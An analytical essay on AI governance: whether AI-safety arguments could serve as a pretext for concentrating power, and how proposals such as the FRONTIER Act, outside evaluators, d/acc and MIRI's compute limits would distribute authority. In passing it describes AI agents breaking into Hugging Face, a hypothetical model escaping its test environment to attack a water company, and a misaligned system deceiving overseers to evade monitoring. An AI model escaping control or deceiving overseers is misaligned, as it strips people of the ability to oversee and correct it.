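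Wæver's theory of securitization allows for dishonest use. He writes that "power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue, and he compares opposing them to playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. During the Cold War, the communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost all contact between their citizens and the West as a potential threat. Western supporters of détente tried to make those governments feel less threatened, so that they would have fewer excuses for repression.

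Securitisation can also fail. In 1989 the same governments lost confidence in themselves, and nobody in the ruling elite wanted to make the usual call for order. Wæver stresses that leaders who invoke security risk their authority, because everyone will notice if the call goes unanswered.

The theory doesn't address whether a threat is real. Some of its critics think climate change is so dangerous that governments ought to securitise it, and someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could reasonably say the same about AI. According to the theory, though, securitising a threat means that the public gives up its ordinary means of checking the government just when the government takes on the most power.

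### Vague terms in hostile hands

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this kind of worry to the language of AI safety in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), which is about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He sided with Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons but thought the company, like the safety community in general, had been naive to ask for regulation.

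Patel accepts the reason for asking. Safeguards are expensive and slow a developer down, so they achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them. His objection is that phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants them to mean. He gives some examples of how a "power hungry leader" might use them:

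- A model tells users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake. The government calls the model manipulative and blocks its release.
- A model refuses to help with mass surveillance, which makes it a threat to national security.
- A developer trains a model to refuse orders that violate the constitution. The government calls this an autonomy risk, since the model acts on its own judgement.

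The last example is the most troubling because it exploits a real disagreement among safety researchers. Many of them worry about AI systems that override human instructions, so an official could quote their work accurately while demanding a model that would help arrest the opposition.

Patel supports the argument by pointing out that the government had already threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and with a 2018 power meant to keep components made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. Neither law concerns AI safety. If officials can stretch those laws, he asks, why give them one made for controlling AI?

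This evidence supports a different conclusion equally well. If a government can already coerce AI companies with unrelated laws, refusing to pass an AI law won't protect them. A well-drafted AI law might even protect them by stating what officials may not do. For example, the draft bill that Ackerman attacked would, by Ackerman's account, let regulators intervene only when a model could cause mass casualties or vast damage. An official would find it hard to apply that standard to a chatbot's opinion of tariffs. But Ackerman complained that the bill left too much out, which is a usual drawback of narrow definitions because the limits that make them harder to abuse also make them easier to evade.

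Patel thinks the strongest objection to his view is that no government will leave such a powerful technology unregulated, and that regulation could help developers coordinate. He admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a would-be despot. He would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as AI-powered surveillance. These bans would work better against misuse than against misalignment, because when an AI system escapes its developer's control, there is no criminal user to arrest.

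His position also depends on his forecast that many companies will reach the frontier, so that the government can always buy from someone else. He agrees that if only one organisation could build armies of robots and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, it shouldn't be a private company.

### Fear, secrecy and the cost of objecting

Vague terms matter more when people are frightened. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made this argument in religious language. In *Part II*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discusses two novels from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. He thinks both have a plot hole, because neither author explains why everyone submits to a villain who simply gives hypnotic speeches.

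Thiel argues that since 1945 people have feared weapons that could destroy everything, as they did not in 1900. He thinks a modern Antichrist could therefore take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and then offering protection. The Antichrist's slogan in the Bible is "peace and safety". Thiel has nothing against either, but thinks they justify far more when the alternative is the end of the world than they would have in 1750.

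The argument works without the theology. The worse the danger, the more freedom people will give up to avoid it, and no danger is worse than extinction. Thiel applies this to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He says a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone, anywhere, from programming a dangerous AI, and a state able to do that could control everything else. He compares such a state to an East Germany with no escape.

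Thiel called one-world governance "the default political solution" to existential risks in a *New York Times* interview, which d'Ancona quotes in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. He believes people neglect the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to the other dangers, and concludes that they should worry about it more than about Armageddon.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a danger can be neglected and still be unlikely. This one is also less neglected than he suggests, since Bostrom himself warns about it. Some history also counts against the theory. The interview includes a clip from a 1946 film about atomic energy, and Thiel sums up the choice people faced then as "one world or none", but eighty years of nuclear fear have produced nothing like a world state. Fear may do more to centralise power within a country, where the government already has police and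 courts and needs only the public's consent to use them more freely.

Thiel has also become harsher about the people he disagrees with. In his 2025 lectures, as Reason (2025) reported, he called Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* describes a follow-up essay from July 2026, "The Pope and the Antichrist". According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel doesn't think the legionnaires know what they are doing. The legionnaires he describes have the same role as Yandle's Baptists, because they sincerely want treaties and regulators, which he expects a future ruler to take over.

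Lichtenberg objects that the theory condemns almost everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, such as Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments and benefits from light oversight. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but Thiel uses the same kind of argument against safety advocates, and it can't show that either side is wrong. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if regulators are serving the Antichrist, nobody can sensibly discuss whether a particular rule is well designed. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views written for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), includes the premise that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Someone who sees other sources of growth has less to lose from slowing AI down.

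Secrecy makes the problem worse. Patel describes how the National Security Agency used the 2001 Patriot Act, which let it collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency decided that every phone record in America was relevant because some might prove useful one day. A secret court approved the programme, which ran for years before Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it in 2013. All the conditions that critics fear with AI were present. The public was frightened, the law's key word was vague, and nobody outside could challenge how it was interpreted. With AI, even the evidence of danger may be held by a few companies and agencies, and Leicht expects classification to keep it there.

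People who object to safety measures also risk looking callous. Opponents of an emergency power over AI may have to explain why they would risk everyone's life, which opponents of a new tax don't have to do. If the evidence is secret, they can't argue that the risk is worth taking. Honest objectors then stay quiet, and officials hear mostly from supporters and from people whose commercial interests make them easy to attack.

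### Governments and companies that stand to gain

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or public ownership "in the name of safety, security, job protection, wealth-sharing, etc." He notes that talk of nationalising AI grew louder after ChatGPT appeared, and again after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, a safety warning that became an argument for taking over AI companies.

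Thierer objects to both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing. He thinks both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that once the government owns part of an industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, so political judgement replaces competition. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

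Thierer's list of reasons weakens the charge against safety advocates in particular. Sanders wants a public stake mainly to share the wealth, and Thierer opposes that plan just as strongly. If people would demand public ownership of AI for jobs or dividends even without the safety argument, safety advocates are only one of several groups giving cover to those who want power.

Companies may gain as much power from safety advocacy as governments do. Howard (2023) made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which criticised the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper recommended safety standards for the most capable models and considered licensing their developers. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

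Howard argues that because a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm. The only way to be sure that the public won't misuse it is to withhold the model itself and offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's employees still have the full model and can study it, modify it and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants power will then try to get a job at one of these companies, or at the agency that licenses them. Howard thinks this agency might become "the most powerful group in the world".

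This argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives at the start. The regulation creates positions that ambitious people will want, and over time those people fill them. The argument also applies to a government project, perhaps more strongly, because there would be only one such project.

However, Howard also argues that limits on AI are futile because thieves can copy models and volunteers can train new ones by linking their home computers. If limits are that easy to evade, they can't also give a handful of insiders a secure monopoly. Howard would presumably reply that the law-abiding public would lose access while the rich and the unscrupulous kept it. That fear is coherent, but such a world would have many dangerous actors, which safety advocates fear as well.

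Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it, arguing that a model can't do harm until someone uses it. But developers use their own models, often long before the public does, so a rule that begins at release would not cover an accident during testing.

By 2026 the argument's target had shifted from white papers to the industry's own leaders. In Reason's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), Matthew Petti accuses them of joining other would-be regulators in trying to keep AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". Petti thinks banning uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself. Petti's explanation is that the developers and the people who warn against them share an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon replace humanity.

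Petti's main evidence is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known safety researchers. Even in the happier one, the US government forces all the AI companies to merge under presidential control, and the story ends with a world government run by a benevolent AI. It is reasonable to be alarmed that this counts as the good ending, but a scenario isn't a policy proposal. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants developers to report publicly on their internal systems, which is the opposite of the secrecy that Petti attributes to the movement.

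Yandle noticed that companies sometimes make moral arguments for policies that profit them. When Congress threatened the subsidy for ethanol made from corn, the growers' association began warning about global warming, and the subsidy survived. Critics suspect Anthropic of something similar. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports the investor Gavin Baker's claim that several people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as a sign that the company wanted to decide, with the US government, who could use the most advanced AI. Amodei responded with a long defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation. Baker's story is hearsay and is very weak evidence of anyone's motives.

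Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. A writer quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says that its leaders lobbied to kill or water down helpful rules. A company that hoped to profit from regulation wouldn't usually try to kill it, but both accusations can be true, because a company may support rules that burden its rivals and oppose rules that burden itself. Checking this would mean going through a bill clause by clause to see which clauses the company fought for.

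### The critique from the left

Libertarians fear that safety will make the state too strong. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) fears nearly the opposite, that it will produce a great deal of administration without changing who holds power. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris tried to include both threats to humanity and everyday harms in the term "AI safety".

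Chen borrows a historical parallel from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and spoke of a "right to safety and security", which it defined as freedom from "lawless" violence. That definition made lawful police violence seem acceptable, so reformers modernised police departments and improved their procedures. Murakawa argues that this well-meant work helped fill America's prisons.

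Chen expects AI to follow the same course. Activists who object to constant data collection, or to the loss of workers' bargaining power, will only be able to ask whether a company has completed its audits and risk assessments. A company could pass them all and keep doing what the activists objected to. The result would be a "techno-bureaucracy" that makes the existing system look respectable.

In this version, a focus on safety benefits institutions that already have power, rather than helping anyone seize it, by drawing attention away from other questions about them. Chen therefore wants governments to challenge the business model, whereas Thierer wants them to do less. The parallel with policing is only suggestive, however. A procedure for testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen doesn't legitimise surveillance in the way that a definition of lawful violence legitimised policing.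 But such testing does take up limited time and political attention, and Chen's own concession that "of course, AI should be safe" illustrates how hard it is to argue against anything labelled safety.

### A movement that gathers power

Richard Ngo makes a more sympathetic criticism in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He calls the safety community "structurally power-seeking" because its members raise large sums of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who share their worries when giving out jobs and grants. He also cites their attempts to shape the values of AI systems and to keep some research and models from being published.

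Ngo acknowledges that every campaign does some of this, but he thinks the safety community does more than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about effectiveness, believes that time is short, and concentrates on persuading elites. He offers no measurements, and large charities also raise money and recruit students. Trying to decide what values the world's AI systems will have is much more unusual.

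Outsiders can't directly observe the advocates' motives, and selfish people would do many of the same things. So outsiders look at who gains power and discount the stated reasons. Ngo considers this sensible because people often invent arguments to justify what they already wanted. This suspicion has led to hostile journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy and a movement in favour of open-source AI.

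Ngo predicts that as AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will get involved. Advocates who have spent years building ways to control AI may then lose those controls to the newcomers. He therefore recommends work that looks legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also thinks advocates should care less about whether decision-makers already agree with them and more about whether those decision-makers are competent.

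He warns especially against believing it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome. Anyone who believes this will try to control other people, because those people might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the plan looks less likely to work, and the advocate concludes that more control is needed.

One reader proposed instead that the community get better at winning power struggles, and admitted that this would be uncooperative. Another, looking back, thought that Ngo had his facts right but that his advice was of little use. This reader argued that in the American electoral system, any issue that attracts enough attention becomes partisan, however politely its advocates behave, and that advocates can't avoid the backlash because they need attention to pass laws. If that is right, a modest manner won't protect the cause from politicians who want to use it, and advocates will have to rely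 on what the laws permit.

### Is AI safety an unusually good pretext?

None of these arguments shows that AI is safe. Bootleggers profit from a ban on alcohol whether or not alcohol is harmful, and a tyrant could use an accurate forecast of disaster as an excuse to seize power.

Almost any public good can provide the same cover. Communist governments cited order, the National Security Agency cited terrorism, and corn growers cited global warming. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by another economist with long experience in government, finds that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically between administrations. An official who loses one excuse can usually find another. Abandoning every cause that someone might abuse would mean abandoning public health and national defence too.

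The critics therefore have to show that AI safety would help a would-be ruler more than the excuses already available, and there are some reasons to think it might. Most dangers have a limit, so people can weigh a measure against the damage it would prevent, but extinction outweighs almost any harm the measure could do. It is also difficult to tell whether the danger was real. If a government shuts down an AI project and no disaster follows, a successful rescue looks the same as a false alarm, whereas citizens in an epidemic can see that the hospitals are full. Finally, control of a frontier model gives a government a tool for watching and influencing its citizens, which emergency control of a vaccine does not.

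People who would normally resist centralised power might also accept it when it is justified on safety grounds. A civil-liberties lawyer who distrusts generals, for example, may listen to a worried scientist. The Baptists have this effect in Yandle's theory, and it is probably the best reason for safety advocates to accept that the criticism applies to them.

However, a terrorist attack can persuade a country within days that a threat is real, whereas many people still find the idea of AI killing everyone far-fetched. Because of the backlash that Ngo describes, any grand claim about AI risk also meets organised opposition. And if a president said that a chatbot critical of tariffs was a catastrophic risk, safety researchers would be well placed to call this nonsense, provided that they could see the evidence and were free to speak.

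Above all, governments already have a better pretext in national security. It comes with existing laws, established secrecy and courts that habitually defer to the government. In the dispute that prompted Patel's essay, the Pentagon relied on a supply-chain law and a wartime production law, and it wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company had imposed partly for safety reasons. The dispute is evidence that a government is willing to coerce an AI company, but not that it would use AI safety to do so.

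So AI safety is probably not an unusually good pretext in ordinary times. It could become one after a visible disaster, when the public is frightened, the evidence is classified and the law contains phrases like Patel's "autonomy risk". Advocates can't control the first two conditions, but they often help to write the law. For each proposed power, they could ask what an official who cared nothing about safety could do with it. Such an official could do very little with a duty to publish test results, but a power to block any model that poses an "autonomy risk" would let him choose which models people may use.

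## The case that safety does not require concentrated power

In early 2026, many people who had long wanted governments to regulate AI supported Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. The investor Marc Andreessen accused them of inconsistency, writing that everyone who had been "in favor of government control of AI" now opposed it.

Wiblin answers the charge with a comparison. A voter can support a law that lets the city's fire chief close streets for public safety, and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers. The voter cares about how the chief uses the power, so the voter's view doesn't fit on a single scale from less government to more. Similarly, someone who wants inspectors to check how companies train frontier models can oppose an official who punishes a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

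Wiblin also defends judging a procedure partly by its results. Someone might think that cities should set their own planning rules, yet dislike a mayor who blocks all new housing. It isn't hypocritical to weigh the principle against the outcome.

This answers Andreessen, but it leaves a problem for anyone drafting a law, because a statute can't grant a power on condition that good people hold office. A sensible law on street closures would say when the chief may close a street and let drivers challenge the decision in court. Advocates who asked for government control without naming such terms are more open to Andreessen's charge than Wiblin admits. One reader of Wiblin's piece complained that many people in the community had become uncritical supporters of Anthropic just because its opponent was behaving badly.

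### How rules move power

AI development already favours large organisations. Bigger models trained with more computing power tend to work better, so the best ones come from the few developers that can afford them. Regulation can strengthen or weaken this tendency, depending on its details.

If a government stopped all six leading developers from training larger models for a year, smaller developers would have time to catch up and power would spread. If it stopped only three, the other three would extend their lead and power would become more concentrated. Both measures count as "more government" on Andreessen's scale, but they have opposite effects on how many organisations hold advanced AI. A rule that slowed progress in chips would probably spread power too, because rich developers would gain less from buying the most hardware.

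However, spreading power can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched teams take the largest risks when they know how close they are. If a pause lets five followers catch up with the leader, the race that follows could be more dangerous, unless the developers use the pause to agree on common precautions.

Licensing also concentrates more power when officials can refuse licences on vague grounds. Politicians would fight for control of a panel that could veto any use of AI it found inappropriate. Its members would also have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved misalignment, since the panel would then have little left to do. Legislators could limit the panel to specific safety tests, forbid political uses of its powers, give applicants a right of appeal, and separately ban the government from using AI for mass censorship.

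Some safety advocates oppose centralisation on safety grounds. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, lists centralisation among the ways the AI safety movement could do great harm, because it might lead to an AI takeover. He doesn't explain how, but one fairly clear route is that a misaligned system inside a single national project would have to deceive only one group of overseers and, if it succeeded, would face no rival system of similar strength. Ngo compares this danger to the harm done by environmentalism, which he thinks helped cause climate change by blocking nuclear power. He told his audience to take such claims at about 80 per cent of their stated strength.

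Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) turn the same preference into a general theory in *The Digital Gorilla*. They treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already influence who gets a job or a loan. They want each of the four to check the others, as in a federal constitution with separated powers. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they acknowledge that it assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can already distribute power, so it offers less help to a country whose government has begun to ignore its courts.

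### Making attacks less damaging

A society that can withstand an attack has less need to control everyone who might attempt one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made this the basis of an approach he called d/acc in November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin takes the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously but distrusts remedies that put one group in charge. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws.

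Suppose a chatbot helps a novice to make a dangerous virus. Under central control, the government tries to stop the novice from getting the chatbot, or monitors what the novice types. Under d/acc, offices and schools already filter their air, laboratories that test sewage detect the new virus early, and factories are ready to produce a vaccine. The virus infects far fewer people, and nobody has to read private messages. These defences are also hard to abuse, since equipment such as air filters would give a would-be dictator very little power over people.

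The main difficulty is that a country needs years to refit its buildings, while a new model can appear in months. Some attacks may also have no good defence, like the home-made atomic bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment. Better ventilation would do nothing against a misaligned AI that had taken over a country's computer networks, though more secure software might make such a takeover harder.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They think restricting AI this way leaves everyone dependent on the few who hold it and requires more and more control as AI gets cheaper. They also argue that defences often work better outside the model. A chatbot asked to write a polite email from a bank can't easily distinguish a bank employee from a fraudster,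 but an email provider can see that the same message went to 100,000 strangers from a suspicious address.

In November 2026 they published the statement *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. The three describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving rapidly and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. They still think AI's effects will depend most on how quickly people and organisations adapt, and they consider resilience the most neglected protection against its risks.

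Narayanan and Kapoor don't prioritise safety in the same way as many of its supporters, because they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. Their argument for relying mainly on resilience depends on harms being small and gradual enough for people to learn from them. Someone who expects a sudden and irreversible loss of control can't accept that argument. But a pessimist could still support stronger hospitals and safer software, which would help under either forecast and require little new state power over AI.

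### Dividing authority

Governments are unlikely to wait while society builds its defences. Leicht, writing in August 2026, expects the US government to tighten its control over frontier AI whatever anyone says, because the security risks are real and officials have the means and the motive. Leicht still thinks many small measures could make each new overreach less attractive and keep some authority away from the intelligence agencies and the president, and calls this attitude "optimistic fatalism".

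The most immediate proposal is to keep civilian agencies involved. While they take part, elected politicians retain some oversight and Congress can still correct mistakes. Leicht's example is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which seemed unlikely to survive before officials brought it back into policymaking. Leicht takes this as evidence that a competent civilian agency can regain influence even when concern about security is widespread. It is only one example, and the officials who brought the centre back could push it aside again.

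Leicht also wants Congress to pass a law before the next crisis, even if that makes the law somewhat worse. A more careful bill would have to wait for a new Congress, and by then much of the power might already have moved. Lawmakers who act late and in a panic also tend to give the executive more power, as Leicht thinks they did with the Patriot Act. But a vague law passed quickly in calm times could be as easy to abuse as one passed in a panic, so the argument for haste works only if the law is narrow.

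Outside evaluators are the most important part of the plan. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research got the job of finding out what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks safety advocates would have been much less comfortable if the job had gone to an intelligence agency that lacked the necessary skills. If outsiders are better at testing models than the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency can't easily claim that only it is competent to test them. A civilian department with little money can also use the outside evaluators' findings to argue its case within the government.

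Evaluators can't reveal what companies and agencies hide from them, so Leicht wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work where AI developers and the defence establishment overlap. Another idea is an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines crashes and can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone. Such an investigator suits a country worried about centralisation because it can embarrass a company or a minister but can't control either. Leicht would prefer to give those investigative powers to outside groups.

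Leicht thinks a coalition could form behind these proposals. Safety advocates fear that a security agency would sacrifice safety to short-term political aims, while people who want faster progress fear that it would ignore the benefits of AI. But Leicht admits that none of the proposals would withstand a government determined to defeat them. They work because many officials don't want responsibility for every strange new risk and would gladly let someone else handle it. They protect better against gradual drift than against a president planning to seize power.

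### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Leicht favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

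Its duties grow with the size of the developer. The table below follows the tiers in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties listed for the tiers above it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun or completed training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
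| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the developer continuously |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

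The licensed verifiers would be private organisations that judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. They would report at least every six months. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. It also keeps much of the expertise outside government. But each developer would choose its own verifier, so verifiers would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence, though it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

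The greatest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop a developer from training, releasing or even using a model. The Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do one of the following:

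- give help with a weapon that isn't publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. This order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days of the request, and the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary can then issue a written final order. It lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days, and a federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

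These limits address much of Patel's complaint about vague terms. The phrase about evading a user's control resembles his "autonomy risk", but a model that refused an illegal order would meet the definition only if the refusal also risked mass casualties or enormous damage.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This is unusual for a safety law because it would take away informal powers that the executive already exercises. However, the clause wouldn't apply to restrictions imposed for other reasons, such as espionage or a dispute over a military contract, so a president could get around it by citing one of those. The government's case against Anthropic, for example, rested on a supply-chain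 law.

Some other features should worry anyone who wants to divide power:

- No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Six weeks would be long enough to keep a product off the market before an election.
- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill wouldn't restrain the government's own uses of AI.
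- States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk reports, audits or incidents. State attorneys general could still receive many of the reports and sue developers for violations, but state legislatures would lose a power they now have.
- Employees could report incidents confidentially, as any member of the public could, but the bill has no section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

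A weak regulator could be a problem too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks the bill gives to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, such as licensing verifiers and reviewing incident reports, and argues that the bill does little to set up an office to perform them. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill does not provide for a Senate vote. An office without enough engineers would be open to capture by the companies it oversees.

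In September 2026, the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam wanted the committee to work on the bill that month and to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had passed a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

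### Comparing four measures

Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and breaks into a water company's computers. The table compares four ways a government could prepare for such an event, each of which would give officials different powers. The first two resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act. The secret review is hypothetical, though Leicht fears that Executive Order 14409, which gives the NSA a central role in examining new models, could lead to something like it.

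| Measure | Who receives power | Officials' discretion | Secrecy | Ease of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting duty | A civilian office, which gains information only | Low: the law lists what counts | Medium: reports are confidential, but Congress gets a yearly summary | Easy: officials lose only information |
| Outside testing | Several private verifiers and the office that licenses them | Medium: verifiers use their judgement, and officials can revoke licences | Low to medium: the public sees an edited report | Fairly easy, though verifiers would lobby to keep their business |
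| Secret release review | An intelligence agency | High: nobody outside can check its reasons | High | Hard: critics can't show that it has failed |
| Single state project | The head of government and a few officials | Very high: the builder also decides how to use the model | High | Very hard: private rivals have closed, and the state owns the models |

Under the reporting duty, the developer would tell the government about the break-in within 72 hours. A malicious official could leak the report to hurt the company, but couldn't order the company to do anything. Outside testers would investigate why the model escaped and recommend repairs. To misuse the testers, the official would have to threaten their licences and hope none complained in public.

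The secret reviewers could block the model's release, which might prevent a second break-in. They could also block a rival model because its developer had annoyed the president, and give the same classified explanation. In the state project, the people who let the model escape would decide whether to tell anyone. An official there who wanted to attack an opponent's computers would already have a model that could do it.

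A reporting duty is easier to reverse than a state AI project. Parliament can abolish the duty quickly and leave the industry much as it was. It could vote to end the project just as quickly, but rebuilding five independent developers would take years, and the project's leaders would have an extremely capable AI to help them resist.

The measures that are hardest to abuse also do the least to stop a determined developer. Reports come after an incident, and testers can only make recommendations. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fill part of this gap by combining strong powers with narrow grounds and short deadlines. But they apply to one developer at a time, and only within the United States.

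### Who would enforce a strict limit?

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone want a general halt, which is much harder to enforce than a pause at one company. The best-known supporter is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. In late 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Owners of any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The draft would also restrict research that would let people build stronger AI with fewer chips.

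Such a ban has to stop almost every violator, because a single violation could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. If AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, voluntary standards and competing evaluators won't be enough, and somebody must be strong enough to make everyone stop. This is a serious challenge to anyone who still prioritises safety but drops the heuristic.

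Critics call this degree of control over computing hardware draconian and fear that it could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. It could intrude on far more people than the controls on uranium, which supporters often cite as a precedent. Governments can control uranium without oppressing anyone because large quantities of it have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore the millions of people who use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many kinds of people, and nobody has found a technical way to identify only the dangerous computations while keeping all the others private. Whoever enforced the limits could therefore learn what companies, universities and political movements were computing and decide which of them might continue.

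The critics think this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening. A leader who controlled the chips could use AI to monitor opponents while denying them access to it, and might never have to give up power. Some critics believe the result could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast and lasting suffering. They accept that some controls may be justified, such as export restrictions and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers, but they think stricter controls carry a greater risk of tyranny.

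MIRI's supporters can answer that the necessary surveillance is narrower than it sounds. Frontier training takes place in huge buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so inspectors wouldn't need to enter anyone's home. The United States and China would also inspect each other under a treaty, and neither would hold all the power. This is a good reply for the largest data centres, but it is weaker for a cluster of 16 chips, which fits in two servers and could belong to a university department. Although the treaty would divide power between governments, it would increase each government's power over its own citizens.

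Buterin has suggested a way to have strong enforcement with very little discretion. In January 2025 he described a temporary emergency brake for use if milder measures, such as liability rules, proved too weak. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies sent them digital signatures every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off an opposition newspaper's data centre while leaving the government's running. He thought this might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare.

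This would remove the power a would-be ruler most wants, which is to choose whom to restrict, but it wouldn't remove the danger of blackmail. Because all three bodies must sign, any one could shut down the world's AI by refusing, and a government that had captured one body and hidden a stock of unrestricted chips would gain enormously from a shutdown. Manufacturers would also have to build the mechanism into new chips years before anyone needed it, and it wouldn't affect older chips.

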